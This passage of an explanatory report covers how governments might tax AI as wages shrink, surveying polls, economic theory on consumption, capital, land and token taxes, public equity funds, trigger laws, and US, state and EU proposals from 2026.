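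War also increases the need for money, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of fairness. But that need does not explain why governments put so much of the tax increase on a small number of rich people. The difference between countries that mobilised and those that did not is good evidence that sacrifice mattered.

People could make a similar argument about AI if they thought the state had favoured its owners. Governments tax wages more heavily than machines, and some have given data centres tax breaks. Some people also argue that the public contributed to the technology without being paid. Scott Santens, a basic-income campaigner, wrote in reply to a survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, that everybody's work had gone into the training data, so everybody deserved a share. This claim is closer to the wartime argument than to the usual appeal to ability to pay,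 but nobody has been conscripted, and millions of people use AI by choice.

### What Americans tell pollsters about taxing AI

Taxes on AI companies are popular in surveys, though the level of support depends heavily on the question. For *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, the polling firm Verasight gave adults seven ideas and let them choose any they would ask policymakers to adopt. Taxing AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend came first, with 39.9 percent. Free retraining got 37.3 percent, easier access to unemployment benefits 36.3 percent, and doing nothing 8.7 percent.

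In July 2026 The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reported on another Verasight survey, in which 69 percent of 1,690 adults favoured forcing AI companies to transfer half of their shares to a public fund, as a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would require. The much higher support for this than for taxing the companies probably reflects the question format. People choosing from a list tend to pick only their favourites, while a question about a single policy also counts everyone who mildly likes it.

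Support also depends on how the money would be spent. In the Data for Progress survey, 74 percent of voters supported a tax on AI companies to fund job training, 70 percent supported one to fund larger unemployment benefits, and 59 percent supported one to fund a universal basic income. In another poll, of American workers, 69 percent supported taxing large companies that replace workers with AI to pay for an unemployment fund, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. That was the least popular idea in the poll, while free training had 84 percent support.

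Some poll wording pushes people towards an answer. In one question quoted by Gizmodo, respondents chose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for tech companies to keep innovating, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Nearly 60 percent chose help for workers. The result would presumably have been different if the question had described the incentives as creating jobs.

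CSAIP took a more careful approach in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), testing 79 economic policies on 56,000 people and showing them arguments for and against. The group warns that some policies large enough to match the problem would struggle to win public support. Views of AI itself are also divided. In a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57 percent thought AI was moving too fast, 44 percent were optimistic about its future and 41 percent were pessimistic.

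All the tax questions named companies as the payers. If companies passed the tax on in higher prices, as Bäcker expected employers to do with the machine levy, customers would pay part of it, and the answers might change once opponents pointed this out. In 2010, Washington State voted on an income tax only on individuals earning over $200,000 and couples earning over $400,000. The proposal led in early polls, but after a campaign against it, 64 percent of voters rejected it.

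### The British reaction to a paper on tax and AI

In August 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank close to Britain's Labour government, published a paper on tax reform by Ben Ansell, a political scientist at Oxford. IPPR's *Taxing times* summarises his three proposals for an economy transformed by AI: a progressive consumption tax with a tax-free allowance or a basic income, a "token tax" on the use of AI models, and a tax on unearned AI profits if wealth became extremely concentrated. He also proposed higher taxes on property and capital gains.

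Newspapers covered the AI taxes very differently. The National (2026) led with the token tax and quoted the paper's warning that Britain could put its own firms at a disadvantage if it acted alone. City AM's *State pension set to pile pain on next generation of taxpayers* led with pensions and mentioned AI only at the end. The press release, IPPR's *Nearly four-fifths of Britain’s rising fiscal costs will come from ageing* (2026), also put ageing in the headline, which partly explains the difference.

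The anger was directed at one of Ansell's smallest proposals. Employees under 65 pay national insurance, Britain's payroll tax, at 2 percent on earnings above £50,270, and Ansell wanted people over 65 who still worked to pay it too. A pensioner earning £60,000 would owe about £200 a year. *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?* (Ansell, 2026) reports that Mel Stride, then the opposition's finance spokesman, condemned the idea, as did columnists in the *Mail on Sunday* and the *Express*. The AI taxes made no tabloid headlines. *My week as a tax radical* (Ansell, 2026) also describes a handwritten note that told him, in capitals, to show some humility.

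The quiet reception of the AI taxes is weak evidence that voters would accept them, because nobody could yet work out what they personally would pay. Pensioners could immediately work out what they would pay in national insurance. IPPR blames Britain's lack of reform partly on a press that concentrates on the losers from any tax rise, and partly on politicians who respond by choosing less visible increases.

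The government's Budget in late October did the opposite. From April 2027, pensioners whose income is no higher than the full new state pension of £13,036 will pay no income tax. Thompson (2026), in *You Can Certainly Tell Pensioners Vote*, calculates that a worker with the same income will pay about £130 in income tax and national insurance.

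## Options for replacing wage taxes: theory and proposals

Economists who study how to tax an economy with little paid work mostly recommend taxing consumption first and capital later. If a country with a 20 percent VAT lost wage taxes worth 5 percent of GDP, it would need to raise its VAT rate to between 27 and 51 percent to replace them. The rate depends on whether the country can tax the profits that replace wages, and on how much of those profits the owners spend. No national government has passed a tax designed for this purpose.

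### Consumption first, capital later

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the theory for a world in which machines can do essentially all paid work. In the first stage they consider, wages shrink but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems absorb a growing share of output, for example by building ever more data centres.

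They argue for taxing consumption in the first stage because people pay for what they buy with wages or wealth, so a tax on spending reaches both. A constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a wage tax and a one-off levy on existing wealth, both at rate t ÷ (1 + t). With a 25 percent consumption tax, both rates are 20 percent. As wages shrink, more of the tax falls on wealth.

A tax on the return to capital also falls on owners, but it discourages saving. Suppose a woman saves 100 for 30 years at a return of 5 percent, which grows to 432. A 25 percent consumption tax takes a fifth of her money whether she spends 100 now or 432 later. A 40 percent tax on the return lowers it to 3 percent, so her savings grow to only 243, which is 44 percent less. A neighbour who spends everything at once pays none of this tax. If many people save less, companies have less money to invest.

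Consumption taxes discourage work because they reduce what wages can buy, and this now limits how high governments can set them. The limit weakens as fewer people earn wages. In Korinek and Lockwood's extreme case, where nobody works, the government could keep raising the tax and paying everybody an equal sum until everybody consumed nearly the same amount. In practice, people would evade very high rates or do more for themselves at home. Once such responses prevent further increases, Korinek and Lockwood favour adding a tax on capital income.

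The consumption tax fails in the second stage because hardly any output is sold to consumers. Korinek and Lockwood model an AI system that owns all the capital, while people live on what the government collects from it. Taxing more now leaves less capital to tax later, which they compare to harvesting a tree. In the simplest version, the best annual tax rate on the whole stock of capital, not just the profit, equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If people prefer a steadier income over time and the capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 percent.

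Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, asks in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) why an AI system beyond human control would let anyone tax it. If people stay in control, he thinks governments need few new tools, because most rich countries already tax both consumption and capital. He worries more about displaced workers and about whether people will still see the economic system as legitimate. He would rather subsidise work, including work the market does not pay for, than rely on a universal basic income.

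Korinek and Lockwood, who finished their paper after this comment, agree that current tax systems may be fairly well placed, and thank Weinzierl for the point. His question about control is harder to answer. Governments can't count on taxing AI systems that people no longer control. But the model also fits a world in which a few people legally own the AI companies and reinvest nearly everything. Courts could still enforce a tax there if it took effect before the owners became powerful enough to block it.

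### Higher consumption taxes

Households pay VAT through higher prices. The tax yields about 7 percent of GDP in the average OECD country, so each extra point on a typical 20 percent rate raises about 0.35 percent of GDP. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States could raise all its current tax revenue, about a quarter of GDP, with a 37.5 percent tax on all consumption. An actual VAT would need a higher rate because governments usually exempt some spending, such as rent and health care.

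The main weakness of a higher VAT is that people who have lost their wages pay it too. A government can compensate them with an equal payment to every adult, but this uses up revenue. If GDP per adult is $60,000 and the higher VAT raises 5 percent of GDP, or $3,000 per adult, an annual payment of $1,000 to each adult costs a third of the added revenue.

The closest precedent is the replacement of import duties with VAT, but in those countries shoppers still had wages to spend.

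### Higher taxes on profits and capital income

Companies pay corporate income tax on their profits, and shareholders pay tax on dividends and capital gains. Corporate tax yields about 4 percent of GDP across the OECD, and its base would grow if AI shifted income from wages to profits. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that taxing capital income more effectively would do more for the US budget than any special tax on AI.

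The difficulty is getting the profits to appear on a tax return. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. He cites effective tax rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon, against a legal rate of 21 percent.

Part of the gap comes from a rule that lets American companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. This rule is not a flaw in itself. A company that spends $100 on servers saves $21 in tax at once and later pays 21 percent tax on what the servers earn, so the government in effect covers 21 percent of the cost. An investment that only just covers its costs bears no tax overall, while an exceptionally profitable one is taxed at the full rate. Korinek and Lockwood favour this kind of tax, but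 it works only if companies cannot also deduct interest.

American companies can deduct interest, within limits. If the company borrowed the $100 at 5 percent, it saves another $1.05 in tax in the first year, even if the servers earn only enough to repay the loan. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* describes how this subsidises borrowing for data centres.

Shareholders can also avoid tax by not selling. A founder whose shares rise from $1 million to $1 billion owes no tax on the gain until she sells, and if she dies first, her heirs never pay income tax on it. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to tax such gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs.

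Companies can move profits abroad as well. An AI developer can transfer ownership of its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which then charges the rest of the group licence fees. About 140 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million. If a subsidiary pays only 5 percent, another government can collect the other 10. The United States did not adopt these rules, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American groups from the main top-up charges. A country can still charge these groups 15 percent on profits they report there. Even if every country enforced a 15 percent tax, it would raise less than half as much per dollar of profit as a 35 percent tax raises per dollar of wages.

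In 1917 and 1918, US taxes on incomes and profits brought in several times as much as the country's lost liquor revenue, but companies at that time could not shift profits abroad through licensing agreements.

### Land and other economic rents

A tax on economic rent does not discourage useful activity, because the owner would keep the asset in use anyway. Land is the standard example, because its supply does not shrink when the tax rises. Korinek and Lockwood also list radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits and unique datasets. Owners of these assets cannot easily pass the tax on to others.

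A land tax reduces the value of its own base. Suppose a country's land is worth 150 percent of GDP and earns rent of 6 percent of GDP, a return of 4 percent. Buyers will still want 4 percent after tax, so

land value = rent ÷ (4 percent + tax rate)

An annual land tax of 1 percent cuts the value of land to 120 percent of GDP and raises 1.2 percent of GDP. Raising 5 percent of GDP would take an annual rate of 20 percent, which would cut the value of land to 25 percent of GDP. Homeowners would lose most of their wealth, and banks would hold mortgages larger than the value of the homes. A land tax can therefore help but cannot replace most wage taxes.

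The property taxes that Americans stopped paying in the 1930s are the nearest precedent, but they also fell on buildings, which owners can stop constructing or repairing.

Monopoly profits from AI could be a much larger source of rent. They are hard to identify, because a high profit may be the reward for taking a risk. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion on developing a model, nine fail and one earns $100 billion. The winner seems to have made a windfall of $90 billion, but the ten together only broke even. A 90 percent tax on the windfall would leave them with $19 billion after they had invested $100 billion, and nobody would invest on those terms again. Gordon and Patel also warn that real revenue from a windfall tax may be years away.

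Mineral royalties are the obvious precedent for heavily taxing a valuable rent, but AI companies, unlike mines, can move to another country.

### Taxes on tokens, computing power and robots

A token tax applies to the use of AI models, a compute tax to chips or computing power, and a robot tax to machines. The companies that sell or own the taxed technology would owe the tax, but their customers would probably pay much of it. The advantage of a token tax, Representative Greg Casar argues in The American Prospect, is that AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers.

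The standard objection to token taxes concerns AI that businesses use. Suppose a law firm can draft a contract with AI for $100 or pay people $108 for the same work. A 10 percent token tax raises the cost of AI to $110, so the firm hires people. The work then uses $8 more of the economy's resources, and the government collects no token tax. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want token taxes to apply only to households' purchases, which would make them much like a VAT on AI services. They would mostly leave taxes on chips and robots until the second stage.

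However, the objection does not account for wage taxes, which already push employers towards AI even when a person would do the work for less. A tax on AI could correct that bias. Korinek and Lockwood accept a related argument from Korinek's work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz, that taxing technologies that replace workers can steer inventors towards technologies that help workers. Such taxes stop working this way once labour has lost most of its value.

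Low revenue is a bigger problem. A 3 percent tax on AI sales would raise 1 percent of GDP only if those sales equaled a third of GDP. A 10 percent tax would raise 5 percent of GDP only if they equaled half of GDP. A percentage tax also raises less as AI gets cheaper, unless usage grows enough to compensate. If the price per token falls by 90 percent, people must use ten times as many tokens to keep revenue steady.

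Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect a token tax to lose most of its effect in the long run. Companies can copy AI software onto any number of machines, so once it can do all essential work, hardware becomes the scarce input, and income goes to the owners of chips and robots instead of the owners of software. Growiec and his coauthors find that a token tax might reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, because fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. Later, only taxing capital or spreading its ownership widely would reduce inequality much.

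They also rate compute and robot taxes more highly than Korinek and Lockwood do. They focus on inequality and leave out much of the effect on investment, while Korinek and Lockwood treat slower investment as the main drawback.

The American phone levy is the closest precedent for a tax on one industry's sales, but its base was shrinking, while AI use is growing quickly.

### Public stakes in AI companies

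A government can take newly issued shares in AI companies, and existing shareholders bear the cost because their stakes shrink. For example, if a company with 100 million shares issued another 100 million to a public fund, the fund would own half the company. The fund would then receive part of any profit without a yearly tax that would discourage investment.

Korinek and Lockwood see the shares as insurance, because the shares would probably gain value if AI took over paid work and wage taxes failed. If AI disappointed, they would be worth little, but wage taxes would still bring in money. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), law professors Polcz and Bearer-Friend call a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI.

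The yield could be small for a long time. If the fund owned half of companies worth $4 trillion and withdrew 3 percent a year, it would provide $60 billion, or about 0.2 percent of American GDP. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to raise cash. The most serious weakness is that investors may expect a second levy and build their next company in another country. The government would also be regulating companies whose high profits helped fund its budget.

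Growiec and colleagues discuss universal basic capital, a version in which each citizen holds a share directly. They stress that people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. They also mention basing each company's contribution on its sales in the country, which gives it less reason to leave.

Alaska's fund is the closest precedent for paying citizens from public investments, but Alaska owned the oil and did not have to take it from shareholders.

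### Keeping wage taxes at higher rates

Governments could keep taxing wages and raise the rate. It would need no new tax office, and the people who still had jobs would pay. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that such a tax could raise:

maximum revenue ÷ GDP = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people respond to take-home pay. At 0.5, they work 0.5 percent more when the part of their pay they keep rises by 1 percent. At that value, the maximum is 46 percent of GDP when labour's share is 60 percent, 37 percent when it is 45 percent, and under 10 percent when it is 10 percent.

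These ceilings are far too high to be practical because they require tax rates of 77 to 95 percent. The formula also leaves out people who hide their pay and employers who replace taxed workers with AI. It shows that no tax rate can make up the lost revenue once most wages have gone, but it is little help in judging smaller losses.

The former Soviet states raised payroll tax rates as wages fell, but they started from a much lower rate than rich countries would.

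### What it would take to replace 5 percent of GDP

The comparison below uses a hypothetical rich country with rounded figures. It taxes labour at 35 percent and loses revenue worth 5 percent of GDP when labour's share of GDP falls from 60 to 45.7 percent, close to the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled for 2030. The 14.3 points that labour loses go to owners of capital. Consumer spending is 60 percent of GDP, and 70 percent of it is subject to VAT. VAT is 20 percent and yields 7 percent of GDP. A 20 percent corporate tax on profits worth 20 percent of GDP yields 4 percent of GDP. The public fund pays out 3 percent a year.

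In the middle column, the new capital income goes untaxed because companies report it abroad or do not report it as profit. In the last column, existing taxes take 20 percent of it, so the country needs to find only another 2.1 points.

| Rate or fund needed | New capital income escapes tax | Existing taxes take 20 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| VAT, if owners spend all their new income | 36 percent | 27 percent |
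| VAT, if owners spend half | 42 percent | 30 percent |
| VAT, if owners spend none | 51 percent | 35 percent |
| Corporate tax | 45 percent | 26 percent |
| Wage tax | 46 percent | 40 percent |
| Public fund | 167 percent of GDP | 71 percent of GDP |

Each row assumes that the government uses only that one measure.

VAT rates rise sharply over the first three rows because workers have less to spend. They lose 14.3 points of GDP in pay, or 9.3 after tax. If the AI companies' owners spend nothing in the country, consumer spending falls from 60 to about 51 percent of GDP, and the part subject to VAT falls from 42 to 36 percent of GDP. VAT then has to raise 12 percent of GDP from this smaller base. This is a small version of Korinek and Lockwood's second stage. A government that plans to rely on VAT should therefore ask who will own the AI companies and where those owners will spend their money.

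The required corporate rate is the most sensitive to whether the tax office can find the new profits. If those profits are taxed, the rate rises from 20 to 26 percent, a modest increase to a level that several rich countries already exceed. Taxing only the original profits would require a rate of 45 percent, which may not raise enough. If every 10-point increase drove a tenth of the original profits abroad, the tax could raise at most 7.2 percent of GDP from them, at a rate of 60 percent, which is less than the 9 percent needed. With the new profits included, the same response would raise the required rate only from 26 to 29 percent.

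The fund would take the longest to prepare. If the country saved 1 percent of GDP a year and earned a return 3 percentage points above its growth rate, it would need 39 years to build the smaller fund and 61 to build the larger one.

The United States has no VAT. Korinek and Lockwood put consumption at about two-thirds of American income, so a federal consumption tax that covered half of that spending would need a rate of about 15 percent to raise 5 percent of GDP.

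All these rates restore revenue to its previous share of GDP. If the country already raised about 34 percent of GDP in tax, GDP growth of 7 to 17 percent would bring in as much money as before at the old rates, though public services would probably cost more too. The table also leaves out extra benefits for people without work, so the tax increases needed could be larger.

### When to act

Korinek and Lockwood want governments to prepare now by strengthening consumption taxes, learning to identify economic rents and buying shares in AI companies. They argue that gradual change would do less damage than radical reform after the disruption, and that shares are useful insurance only if the government holds them before they rise in value.

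ITIF sees little reason for new taxes, because it expects displaced workers to find other jobs. Governments might also be able to adjust quickly later, since VAT and capital taxes are, in Weinzierl's view, already familiar. An early tax on chips, computing power or AI services might limit job losses but would delay gains in productivity and pay. Participants at an IMF forum in October 2026 discussed this trade-off, according to the Thai news site Bangkokbiznews (2026).

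Gordon and Patel avoid much of this dispute by arguing that the United States should tax capital income better whatever AI does, because its debt is already rising. The same argument applies to closing the gaps left by interest deductions and untaxed capital gains, which would raise money even if wages held up. It does not apply to a token tax, which would have little purpose if AI displaced few people.

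Dynan and colleagues proposed writing a trigger into law in advance, which is a compromise between acting now and waiting. In the hypothetical country, each one-point fall in labour's share reduces wage tax revenue by 0.35 percent of GDP, about what one point of VAT raises. A law could add one point to VAT for each point that labour's share fell. If existing taxes reached the new profits, a little under half a point would be enough.

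The labour share is awkward to write into law because statisticians revise it, it moves with the business cycle, and it depends on how they count the self-employed. A five-year average would reduce false alarms but react late. If the labour share fell by 3 points a year for five years, the average would show a fall of 9 points instead of 15, so a trigger based on it would replace only 60 percent of the loss.

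Unemployment figures come out sooner, and a bill by Casar, described below, uses them as its trigger. But wages can shrink while people keep their jobs, as they did in the former Soviet states. An unemployment trigger would also raise taxes in an ordinary recession.

A trigger based on wage-tax revenue as a share of GDP would measure the loss directly. But legislators could set it off by cutting wage taxes, so the law would have to adjust for changes in rates. Any trigger also requires a tax that is already in operation. A government without a VAT could not start collecting one within months of reaching the threshold, which is the best reason to introduce new taxes early at low rates.

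### Proposals and laws in December 2026

In the United States, the debate has moved quickly from theory to bills, though none of the proposals below has become law. All the sponsors are Democrats except Sanders, an independent. Leddy describes most of the bills, and *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the rates in Casar's bill.

| Sponsor and date in 2026 | Tax | Use of the money |
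|---|---|---|
| Sen. Bernie Sanders, June | One-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies | Dividends, housing and other public needs |
| Sen. Mark Warner, July | No immediate deduction for AI data centres | Not specified |
| Rep. Greg Casar, August | 2 percent of token value or 3 percent of AI revenue, whichever raises more; rates rise with unemployment | Public jobs in housing, infrastructure and care |
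| Sen. Ron Wyden, August | Tax on data centres' receipts, and loss of several tax breaks | Displaced workers and affected communities |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas, August | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity | Housing, public lands, clean-up and infrastructure |
| Sen. Mark Kelly, September | Contributions from technology companies | Workers, infrastructure and the environment |

Most of these taxes would pay for help to workers or communities rather than replace wage taxes, and all but Sanders's would raise small sums. Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. Losing 5 percent of GDP would cost the United States about $1.5 trillion a year, more than 800 times as much. Sanders's tax would put the stock into a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026).

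Casar's bill addresses two ways that companies could avoid a token tax. It compares token value with revenue, so a company can't escape the tax by pricing tokens cheaply and charging for something else. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to run, nobody sells tokens, so the company that runs the model pays if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. Tax officials would have to decide why a company had installed a model, the same problem that Oberson's robot tax would have raised.

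Wyden's plan, still a discussion paper, proposes a "low single-digit" excise tax on data centres, according to Becker's *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (2026). The tax would also cover data centres in space, reports Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). If an owner registered a data centre in space as a foreign asset, a withholding tax would apply to what American customers paid to use it. The plan itself, Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), projects that the largest cloud companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres this year.

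The Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes, objects that Warner's and Wyden's limits on deductions would push data centres overseas, and says taxing profits would be a better way to share in AI's gains. Economic theory supports the foundation's case for immediate deductions, but only if Congress also restricts the deduction for interest. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute also fears that blocking data centres would send them abroad, but he wants to end their subsidies because he thinks companies would build the centres without them.

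The heads of AI companies have supported the general idea more than any particular bill. Faivre and Cen's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has emphasised taxation as a way to share gains if AI displaces workers. OpenAI has revived Sam Altman's plan for an American Equity Fund, which would distribute gains from owning AI capital. Neither company told Fortune whether it supported the proposed taxes. Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots, and Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay a 10 percent token tax.

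Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 votes there to end debate. This makes an AI tax easier to pass than many AI safety rules, although a president could still veto it.

States have acted sooner. Virginia's legislature approved a tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, apparently the first in America, according to Faivre and Cen. The state's sales-tax exemption for data centres cost it nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). Ohio and Utah have limited their incentives for data centres or attached conditions to them.

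The European Union is considering a 3 percent levy on companies' turnover from certain digital services, including advertising, for its 2028–34 budget, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026). Only companies with at least €50 million of such turnover in the EU and more than €750 million worldwide would pay. Because the levy depends on where customers are, a company could not avoid it by moving its profits to a low-tax country. It would also apply to companies that make no profit, which could hurt young AI firms more than established ones.

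Member states are still arguing over the budget, and Germany wants to cut the proposed total of €2 trillion, according to The Express Tribune's *EU proposes tax on Big Tech to boost budget* (2026). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American lobby group, has criticised the levy. Negotiators aim to discuss the necessary directive in 2027.
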